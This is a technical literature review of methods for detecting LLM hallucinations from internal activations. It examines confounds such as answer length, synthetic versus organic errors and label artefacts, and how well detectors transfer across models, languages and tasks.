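Differences in writing style can also make true and false answers distinguishable. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports that TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than its false ones. A linear classifier trained on sentence-encoder vectors distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.731, which Marín attributes to style rather than truth. This is plausible, but Marín did not test it by rewriting the answers in a common style.

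The two groups may also have different writers. In HaluEval, the right answers came with the questions, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that recognized ChatGPT's phrasing could pick out the wrong answers without reading the source text.

Using another model to label answers can give a detector a cue unrelated to whether an answer is made up. In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o mini sorts answers into correct, incorrect and refusals, and refusals count as hallucinations. A detector would therefore score higher for flagging "I can't tell where Ada keeps her bees", even though that answer makes nothing up.

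### Length as a baseline

*The Illusion of Progress* compares answer length with established detectors on three sets of questions that models answered from memory. The table gives average AUROCs, computed from GPT-4o mini's labels, and each detector's correlation with answer length.

| Score | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Mistral 7B | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 | – |
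| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 | – |
| Eigenscore (variation in hidden states across samples) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 and 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across samples) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.44 and 0.63 |

Some correlation with length is expected, since wrong answers are longer and a working detector gives them higher scores. But if length and Eigenscore were related only through correctness, the AUROCs for Llama would imply a correlation of about 0.13 (assuming normal distributions and groups of equal size). The reported correlation is 0.83, so Eigenscore must depend on length itself or on something closely tied to it.

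Word-matching labels also make detectors that track answer length look better than they are. A common rule labels an answer hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F1 score against a reference answer is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Lyon" and the model answers "Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon". One of the answer's twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.15. This correct answer counts as a hallucination because it is long. On questions from Google searches, one length-tracking detector for Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.925 with ROUGE labels and 0.678 with labels from GPT-4o mini.

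GPT-4o mini also makes labelling errors. Three people checked 200 answers, a sample chosen to include many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. They judged that about a quarter of the answers GPT-4o mini had marked as errors were correct, compared with about 60% of those ROUGE had marked as errors.

Length is also a strong baseline for models that interpret images. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models on chest X-rays, a classifier using length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised it only to 0.858. The hallucination rate did not rise steadily with length, since 59% of the shortest fifth of answers contained hallucinations, compared with 35% of the next fifth. *HalluCXR* attributes the 59% to one model that writes very short answers. When a test set pools several models, length can therefore also reveal which model wrote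 an answer.

A detector can still tell hallucinated answers from grounded ones when the answers are similar in length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into quarters by length, and its detector scores between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter. The score drops to 0.865 among the longest tenth, though that group has only 31 answers.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) applies a different check to a confidence score taken from an answer's first token. It measures how the score correlates with length after removing the part of each that correctness explains. For a Llama model, this weakened the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where length was still related to the score.

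### Probes trained on organic and synthetic errors

Researchers often create synthetic errors because organic ones, which a model makes on its own, take a lot of work to find and label. In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind could detect the other. They used Llama 2 13B for three tasks: summarizing news articles, replying in a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the model's answers. Hallucinations appeared in 28% of the summaries, 70% of the replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions.

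The method for creating synthetic errors varied by task. For news, people edited human-written summaries to make them wrong. For the other two tasks, the team kept a human-written answer and changed the source. In one conversation, the original source called Elvis Presley one of the century's "most significant cultural icons", and the altered source called him one of its "least well-known musicians". For restaurants, the team removed attributes or replaced them at random.

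These are the F1 scores of the best probes at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination:

| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random guessing at the best rate | Organic | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

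The probes did best when they were trained and tested on synthetic errors. But probes trained on synthetic errors detected organic errors, which models make unprompted, no better than chance in restaurant descriptions and only slightly better than chance in conversation. A high score on synthetic errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on organic ones.

The 0.17 on news summaries is the most extreme result. If at least half of the summaries the probe flagged were wrong, it caught only about a tenth of the edited ones. The probe had learned from Llama's writing, but both the edited and the original summaries came from people. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation instructions may be responsible. Or the probe may still have ranked the edited summaries above the originals but scored nearly all the human-written text below its cut-off. AUROC would have shown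 this, because it does not depend on a cut-off.

The synthetic conversation set had equal numbers of contradictions and unsupported additions, while additions were 1.8 times as common as contradictions in organic answers. The probes detected additions more easily than contradictions at every layer.

Two other results suggest the probes relied heavily on the text itself. They reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4 of 40, before the model has done most of its processing. They also worked about as well on hidden states from the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, which were only reading answers the 13B model had written. Probes trained on one task did poorly on the others. The team says this could mean each probe learned quirks of its own data set, or that no consistent sign of hallucination exists.

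### PARALLAX: 22 detectors with and without the answer in the prompt

In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on six test sets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. In four of the sets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, one on medicine and one on law), the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A prompt about Ada's bees might list "Lyon" as correct and "Paris" as a hallucination. The label is part of the text the model reads, so a probe could recover it from the hidden states even if they held no sign of hallucination. The prompts in the other two sets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contained no such pairs.

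Six of the methods were the researchers' own. The table also includes a text-only control and SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe. All figures are AUROCs.

| Method | What it uses | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation contrast | Change in hidden states when a name, number or negation in the answer changes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Contrastive activation | Similarity to the average difference between correct and false answers | 1.00 | 0.87 | – | – |
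| Semantic entropy probe | Predicted disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Activation variance | Variation in hidden states across ten sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| DRIFT | Changes in hidden states between four upper layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Answer expectation | Hidden states just before and after the answer | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
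| SAPLMA | Last token's hidden state at one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Text control | Word similarity between the correct and false answers | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

The researchers treated any score within 0.05 of the text control's as an artefact, so they discounted the perfect scores on HaluEval. For high scores, they also computed confidence intervals and checked that performance fell to chance when they shuffled the labels. As their most direct control, they reran DRIFT on HaluEval with newly generated answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The new answers needed new labels, so part of the drop could come from the labelling.

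The text control is harder to interpret. Its published formula compares the false answer with the correct one and gives a single number for each pair, so it cannot show which of the two is false. It also requires the correct answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have. A classifier trained only on the wording of individual answers would be a fairer comparison.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that DRIFT and SAPLMA, both trained on labelled answers, are the only consistently reliable methods that use internal states. Both scored 0.91 on HaluBench and did moderately well on TruthfulQA. A version of DRIFT that used the upper layers' hidden states directly, without the changes between them, did equally well. Most methods that needed no labels scored close to chance on nearly every test set.

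The text control reached 0.77 on HaluBench, which makes the HaluBench result weaker evidence. The researchers describe HaluBench's answers as freely generated, but Marín lists it with HaluEval among the test sets whose false answers come from models told to write them. The transfer results fit Marín's description better. DRIFT scored 0.725 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval, but 0.307 when trained on RAGTruth, which means it usually ranked true answers as more likely to be hallucinated than false ones.

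DRIFT and SAPLMA both fell to about chance on RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally, but the probes by Rathmayr and colleagues did far better on the same collection. The amount of training data could explain much of this gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers and trained on only 400 of them, while DRIFT converts each answer into 49,164 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues also pooled the tasks, which can raise scores.

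RAGTruth does not show how Llama 3.3 70B behaves when it hallucinates, either, because the model processed answers written by six older models. Agnimo and colleagues point out that the annotations would not apply to regenerated answers. The HaluEval rerun is the paper's clearest test of newly generated answers.

The text and the table also give different scores for RAGTruth. In the text, all the methods score between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table lists 0.78 for activation variance. If 0.78 is correct, one of the team's own methods did far better than DRIFT on organic errors, and the main conclusion about RAGTruth is wrong. The 0.78 may be a misprint, but it needs checking before anyone concludes that RAGTruth's errors can't be detected from activations.

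### The same 212 questions with different false answers

Marín tested how much detection depends on the way false answers are made. The test used 212 questions on subjects including programming, finance, medicine and history. Each had a verified answer based on reliable sources, and a person without expert knowledge wrote a false one from memory. Marín kept the lengths of the two answers within 20% of each other, and the two kinds of answer averaged 56 and 57 words.

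Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote plausible false answers to the same questions. For each pair, a sentence encoder measured which answer was more similar to the question, and the method counted as successful if it was the correct one. Guessing would succeed half the time. The ranges cover four encoders:

| False answers | Success rate | Similarity between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, 500 pairs | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
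| One person, writing from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same questions | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

Marín concludes that methods with very high scores on HaluEval are probably detecting traces of the instruction to write something false. But Claude received the same kind of instruction, and its answers were about as hard to detect as the human ones, which is evidence against this explanation. The HaluEval pairs also differ from the others in their questions and in how length was controlled. Their low similarity suggests that they may even combine answers to different questions. Any of these differences could explain the gap better than who wrote the false answers.

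The comparison shows that a method's success rate can fall by about 20 percentage points on another test set. The rate also varied by subject. It was 57% in fields where answers follow a fixed template, such as explanations of code, and 88% in fields where answers explain how the world works. This may be because a wrong explanation of a database command can keep nearly all the right vocabulary, while a confused explanation of gene editing may include words from a related topic.

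One English speaker wrote all the human answers, so the 69–78% success rate may partly reflect that person's writing habits. Another writer's answers could be easier or harder to detect.

### What this means for distance from the prompt

The high scores on SQuAD in the prompt-distance studies could come largely from answer length. The labelling rule from Bazarova and colleagues requires grounded answers to match a reference exactly, and SQuAD's references are short phrases from the passage, so grounded answers are short while hallucinated answers can be any length. *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025), the June 2025 version of the prompt-distance paper, reports one average length per model rather than separate averages for grounded and hallucinated answers.

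Their figures still allow a rough estimate. Llama 2 7B has 235 grounded and 357 hallucinated SQuAD answers, which average 34 tokens overall. If the grounded ones average 6 tokens, the hallucinated ones must average

(592 × 34 − 235 × 6) / 357 ≈ 52 tokens

The same assumption gives a gap of about 31 tokens for Mistral 7B and 32 for Llama 2 13B. With gaps this large, any head where distance depends on length could separate the groups very well, in either direction. This would help explain how the two versions of the paper found strong but opposite results on SQuAD.

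Other detectors' results fit this explanation. On SQuAD with Llama 2 7B, the untrained distance had an AUROC of 0.979 in June 2025 and SAPLMA had 0.967, but on RAGTruth question answering they scored only 0.741 and 0.731. Whatever separates the SQuAD groups is easy to detect from hidden states but has less effect on the model's uncertainty, since maximum entropy scored 0.593. A difference in answer length would produce this pattern, but so might a real sign of hallucination that is clearer in short factual questions. Counting tokens in the existing answers would help decide between these explanations.

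Random labelling mistakes are a smaller concern. If a share *a* of the answers labelled hallucinated are really grounded, and a share *b* of those labelled grounded are really hallucinated, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

Random mistakes therefore pull a score towards 0.5 and cannot reverse its direction unless *a* + *b* exceeds 1. With 15% of labels wrong in each group, even a perfect detector would score only 0.85. The SQuAD results are well above that, so either few labels are wrong or the mistakes follow a pattern that the detector also picks up. For example, if GPT-4o were more likely to reject long answers, a distance that correlated with length would appear to predict hallucination.

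RAGTruth's human labels avoid this problem, and its grounded answers don't have to match a short reference. Length still predicts hallucination there, so the published results cannot rule out length as a cause of the difference. But the bias should be smaller than on SQuAD, so RAGTruth is the better test of whether hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt.

### A checklist for a controlled test

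1. Use the same question for both kinds of answer, so that topic and difficulty cannot separate them.
2. Match the length, in pairs or narrow bands, and publish the average length of each group.
3. Use the model's own errors. The model whose activations researchers record should write every answer without instructions to be wrong. People should label at least a sample, and refusals should form a separate category.
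4. Swap or remove the source. Run the same answer with the original passage, with one that contradicts it and with none. A score that measures support should change, while one that reflects only the answer's wording should not. LatentAudit's tests include swapped sources, but the altered passages need to read naturally, or the detector may recognize the editing.
5. Add a text-only baseline. Train one simple classifier on the answer's words and another on its length, using the same training answers as the activation detector and no reference answer. The result that matters is how much the activations add.
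6. Test on unseen tasks. Choose the heads, layers, kernel and cut-off on one task, then leave them unchanged on another. Report AUROCs below 0.5 as they are.

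## Does the difference hold across models, languages and tasks?

A classifier trained on some models' answers usually works on another model's answers, as long as the same model reads all of them. Results across languages range from almost no loss to no better than guessing, and classifiers often fail when the task changes. These tests show whether some difference between good and bad answers persists, but not whether hallucinated answers stay closer to the prompt or further from it. The MMD studies do measure that, but only in Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. When heads were chosen from one collection of sentence pairs, hallucinated answers were closer to the prompt on one test set and further from it on another.

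### One observer and six answering models

In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues published the Grounding Probe, a logistic regression trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. Its input is the averaged middle-layer states of an observer model reading another model's answer.

With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, the AUROC ranged from 0.811 on GPT-4's answers to 0.916 on Llama 2 13B's. It averaged 0.857 across the six answering models, compared with 0.894 when all their answers were pooled. Pooling raises the score because the models hallucinate at very different rates. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its answers here and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so a probe scores higher if it can tell which kind of model wrote an answer.

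All six models had also written training answers, so the researchers retrained the probe with each model left out in turn. In their first version, the training data still included the test prompts with other models' answers, because every RAGTruth prompt has an answer from all six models. When the researchers removed those prompts as well, leaving out a model changed the AUROC by −0.003 on average, and by −0.018 to +0.013 for individual models. They estimate that testing on answers from a model absent from training lowers the AUROC by about 0.02 at most.

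That is a good result, but for a fairly small change, since three of the six models belong to the Llama 2 family, all six date from 2023, and annotators followed the same rules throughout. Newer models may make rarer and less obvious errors. The probe did worst on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models that hallucinated least, though the GPT-4 score is imprecise because only 42 of that model's test answers contained a hallucination.

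The probe also outperformed each of the four observers' own verdicts by at least 0.166. For this comparison, the team used a single instruction and did not tune it for any model. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts were worse than guessing, which seems more likely to reflect a badly suited instruction than an inability to compare two texts. Better instructions would probably narrow the gap.

Limiting the probe's capacity mattered more than the choice of observer. Given all 5,120 numbers from Qwen2.5 14B, the probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly (0.9995) but scored only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the input to 512 numbers nearly closed that gap, raising the score on new answers to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect without compression, giving scores of 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers. The useful information therefore doesn't depend on a special set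 of 512 dimensions.

### What a model that only reads can reveal

An observer's hidden states cannot record why another model went wrong. If one model adds "where the Rhône meets the Seine" from a false memory and another guesses it, the observer's hidden states are identical as long as the prompt and answer are the same. The probe must therefore use a property of the texts, either the relation between the answer and the source or something about the answer alone.

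Length is not the main factor. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers in the same tenth of the length range, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. They did not control for style in the same way.

The signal in the hidden states of the model that writes an answer may be largely the same as the signal in a model that only reads it. A model reads its answer as it writes, so its states contain whatever a reading model's states would contain, plus anything specific to writing. To measure the second part, researchers would need to probe the writer and an equally capable observer on the same answers. CH-Wang and colleagues came close to this when they found that probes on other sizes of Llama 2 detected hallucinations in the 13B model's answers about as well as probes on the 13B model itself.

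Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found something similar for trivia questions without a source. They trained a detector on each of several models, using that model's own answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But for any set of answers, the best detector was usually the one based on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, even when another model had written them. The size of the model a detector is based on seems to matter more than whether the detector reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

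If an observer model, which only reads the answers, can detect hallucinations, that is not evidence for or against the proposed mechanisms in attention and memory, because those concern the model that writes the answers. Similarly, if hallucinated answers lie further from the prompt inside a model that only reads them, the distance is a property of the texts.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tested observers more than a year before the Grounding Probe. Gemma 2 models read news articles followed by summaries. A version of GPT-4.1 had written one sentence in each summary, either keeping to the article or adding an invented detail. A linear probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two news collections, and did almost as well when trained on one and tested on the other. However, GPT-4.1 had followed the same instructions to write the errors in both collections,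 so the test doesn't show whether the probe would detect errors produced in other ways.

The team then ran the probe on a million stretches of ordinary text. The lowest-scoring text, which should have been well supported, was consistently repetitive, with recurring phrases, quoted posts and formulaic language. They also added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B as it began to write summaries. A strong push towards "hallucinated" gave a hallucination rate of 86% and little repetition, while a strong push the other way gave rates of 35% for hallucination and 84% for repetition.

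So the direction partly separates new material from repeated material. This would help detect additions like the Seine, and it fits the idea that such answers lie further from the source. It would be less useful for detecting a contradiction made of familiar words. When the task was to detect whether a story's last sentence contradicts its beginning, as when a bald man goes for a haircut, the probe's F1 was 0.75. If half of the endings were contradictory, flagging every ending would score 0.67.

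O'Neill and colleagues also traced which parts of the observer contributed to the score. The feed-forward layers showed the same pattern on all three collections, but the most important attention heads differed between collections. Methods that choose a few heads using one data set may therefore work less well on another.

### Moving a probe to another model's hidden states

The tests so far take hidden states from the same model and vary which model wrote the answers. Training a probe on one model's hidden states and applying it to another's is much harder, because the hundredth number in one model's hidden state has no particular connection to the hundredth in another's. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this with five pairs of models in *CHORD* and got AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

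They did better with relations between hidden states. For tokens *t* and *u* at one layer, they computed

R(t, u) = exp(−|t − u| / τ) · ‖h_t − h_u‖

The second factor is the straight-line distance between the two hidden states. The first factor reduces this distance for tokens that are far apart in the text, and τ sets how quickly the reduction grows with their separation. The resulting values serve as weights in an average of the hidden states. A classifier trained on these averages from one model scored 0.62 to 0.67 on another model. Adding relations between layers and between blocks of coordinates raised the range to 0.69–0.73.

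It's not clear why the feature should transfer between models at all, since it is an average of raw hidden states, expressed in each model's own coordinates. A classifier that received only the distances would be a cleaner test of whether distances carry over between models where coordinates don't. If they do, that would be encouraging for measures like MMD.

The full CHORD detector learns its own relations. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the training models as unseen and favours changes that also improve results on that model. Deng and colleagues trained it on two families of models and tested it on the third, using seven benchmarks that cover questions, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Average AUROCs for the Llama and Qwen models were between 0.79 and 0.83. Most labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether a source supports it, and an answer such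 as "I don't know" counts as truthful.

Even the best layer to probe is hard to carry over from one model to another. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with their weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Linear probes reached 0.904 to 1.000 on four benchmarks. The best layers were around the middle in Llama and Mistral (13 to 18 of 32) but well past it in Qwen (19 to 25 of 28), although Aiersilan describes them as a consistent band across model families.

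Numerical precision can matter too. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded an observer at a different precision from the one used in training, the AUROC dropped by between 0.02 and 0.16. Changing the precision of the same observer can reduce a probe's accuracy more than switching to a new answering model does.

### From English to Arabic

In July 2026, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman compared English and Arabic in *CrossHallu*. They asked six models of up to 14 billion parameters the same 772 TruthfulQA questions in both languages, plus 827 questions from HalluScore, an Arabic test set with more questions about Arab culture and religion. None of the questions comes with a source text, so the hallucinations here are false statements about the world. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 180.

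The detector measures how an answer's hidden states change as they pass through the model, comparing every second layer with the one two layers later. It makes this comparison with cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's values must move to match another's. It also uses attention patterns and token probabilities. None of these features measures the distance between the answer and the prompt.

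The Wasserstein distances between layers mostly reflected the model's architecture. They peaked in the middle layers of Allam, an Arabic–English model, rose gradually in Ministral, and spiked near the start in Qwen2.5 and Silma. Within each model, hallucinated and correct answers followed much the same curve in both languages, so comparing raw distances across models would mainly identify the model. Cosine similarity separated hallucinated from correct answers better, especially in the late layers. But the team shows this with a few representative examples, so it is uncertain how general the result is.

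How well a detector transferred between English and Arabic depended heavily on the model and the direction. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English answers scored 0.780 on Arabic ones, about the same as one trained on Arabic (0.776). For Aya, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, the English-trained detector scored 0.734 on Arabic answers, slightly below the Arabic-trained one (0.760), but the Arabic-trained detector scored only 0.573 on English answers, far below the English-trained one (0.829). For Silma, which its developers adapted for Arabic, the scores in the two directions were 0.433 and 0.439, no better than guessing. Each language's features were rescaled separately before these comparisons, because differences in scale would otherwise have distorted them.

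Training on a different Arabic data set seemed to improve some results. Aya's detector scored 0.865 on HalluScore after training on Arabic TruthfulQA, but 0.798 after training on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA gives a cleaner training signal.

A simpler explanation is that the AUROC gap of 0.067 is due to chance. With HalluScore training, the F1 was exactly 0.970 in all six runs, which is what a detector gets by flagging all 206 test answers if 194 of them are hallucinated and 12 are correct. With so few correct answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies by chance with a standard deviation of almost 0.09, which is larger than the gap.

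### Mixed Hindi and English, before and after the answer

Many people in India write Hindi and English in the same sentence. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, September 2026) tested probes on such text and, unlike the Arabic study, gave the models a source. Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about passages in Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. Singh made the mixed versions by replacing about 40% of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, in the Hindi passages and questions with English words from a dictionary, so the mixed text may not resemble what people write.

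Singh recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, and at the last token of the answer. Probes did better on the state recorded after the answer in all nine combinations of model and language. In English, their AUROC ranged from 0.755 to 0.771 before the answer and from 0.811 to 0.894 after it.

A probe that reads the hidden states before the answer begins can do well just by recognizing hard questions. But Rathmayr and colleagues got only 0.522 to 0.524 when probing at the end of the prompt. Six models answer each prompt in their data, some well and some badly, so recognizing a hard prompt should help less. The figure is still strangely low, because hallucination rates differ so much between RAGTruth's three tasks that a probe which recognized only the task would reach about 0.7. Either the hidden states at that token contain almost no information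 about the task, which is hard to believe, or something went wrong in the measurement.

On text that mixes Hindi and English, Singh's English-trained probes scored 0.876 to 0.917 before the answer and 0.924 to 0.939 after it. Hindi-trained probes scored higher, with 0.939 to 0.953 before the answer and 0.963 to 0.991 after it. Singh concludes that the signal persists in mixed text, and suggests that Hindi-trained probes do better because the mixed sentences keep Hindi grammar.

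The labels make this less convincing. An answer counts as faithful if it shares enough words with a reference answer. Mistral's answers counted as faithful for 60.9% of English questions but only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions (0.8%). If Mistral sometimes replied in English to a Hindi question, a correct reply would share no words with the Hindi reference and count as hallucinated. The probes may then be detecting the language or format of the reply rather than hallucination.

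The mixed-text results are also suspect because English-trained probes did better on mixed text than on English, which suggests that the mixed-text labels are unusually easy to predict. The English results, which include plenty of answers in both groups, are a more reliable guide to how well hidden states reveal whether a passage supports an answer.

### New tasks

The difference holds least well across tasks. In August 2026, Mrykhin and Malykh tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA). Their method inserts a few vectors, usually five or fewer, into the model's input. Training adjusts these vectors together with a linear probe and leaves the model unchanged. The vectors work a little like an instruction, but they are made of numbers learned in training instead of words.

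Within each data set, this method helped in eight of the nine combinations. With Qwen3 32B, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia, from 0.704 to 0.783 on mathematics and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medicine. The same method applied before the answer still beat an ordinary probe applied after it in eight of nine cases. So for closed-book questions, much of the usable information is present before the model answers.

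Using Gemma 3 12B, the team then trained the probes on two of the data sets and tested them on the third. The ordinary probe scored 0.549 on trivia, 0.512 on medicine and 0.568 on mathematics. Adding the extra vectors raised the trivia score to 0.625 and the medicine score only slightly, to 0.527, but lowered the mathematics score to 0.516. The answers are short phrases in trivia, single letters in medicine and worked solutions in mathematics, so the change of format may explain the low scores as much as the change of subject does.

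Tasks with a source text show a milder version of the same problem. Rathmayr and colleagues used HaluEval to test probes trained only on RAGTruth. AUROC was 0.837–0.943 on questions, where artefacts in the prepared answers may have helped, and 0.682–0.804 on conversations, which RAGTruth does not contain. Probes can also transfer poorly between datasets for the same task. Both collections include summaries, but AUROC on them fell from 0.770–0.838 on RAGTruth to 0.643–0.704 on HaluEval.

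Probes may generalize better when trained on more varied text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers on many subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled these items with the help of web search. The probes also worked on short trivia answers, whereas probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones. They could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, a different kind of error from those they were trained to find. These labels, too, record whether a claim is true, not whether a source supports it.

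### Models of 70 billion parameters or more

Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.90 when they also trained small adjustments to the model. A method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers reached 0.71. *CHORD* averaged 0.830 on the same model without training on any Llama model, while SAPLMA, an ordinary hidden-state probe, averaged 0.523 under the same conditions.

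*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) covers 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.965 to 0.979 on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied facts. The 8B version scored at most 0.026 lower on each. HaluEval and TruthfulQA come with prepared answers, which may have raised these scores.

The table compares results for detectors trained in the setting where they were tested with results after a change.

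| Study | Model probed, release year | Task | Change | AUROC, no change | AUROC, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, 2024 | RAGTruth, all tasks | Answering model left out | 0.86 | Within about 0.02 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Four models, 3B–14B, 2024 | Summaries | RAGTruth to HaluEval | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 2024 | Seven benchmarks | New model family | – | 0.83 |
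| Alansari and colleagues | Aya 8B, 2024 | TruthfulQA | English to Arabic | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Aya 8B, 2024 | TruthfulQA | Arabic to English | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Silma 9B, 2024 | TruthfulQA | English to Arabic | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Singh | Three models, 7B–8B, 2024 | Questions on a passage | English to mixed text | 0.95–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Gemma 3 12B, 2025 | Trivia, medicine, mathematics | Unseen data set | – | 0.51–0.63 |
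| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 2024 | Names and dates in long answers | None | 0.87 | – |
| *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* | Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FaithDial | None | 0.97–0.98 | – |

The 70B models in the table are about two years old. Most of the results at that size concern truth or correctness. The main exception is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test of Llama 3.3 70B on RAGTruth, where two probes trained on only 400 answers performed at about chance. None of these studies measures how far a 70B model's answers lie from their prompts, so it is still unknown whether hallucinated answers are closer or further away at that size.
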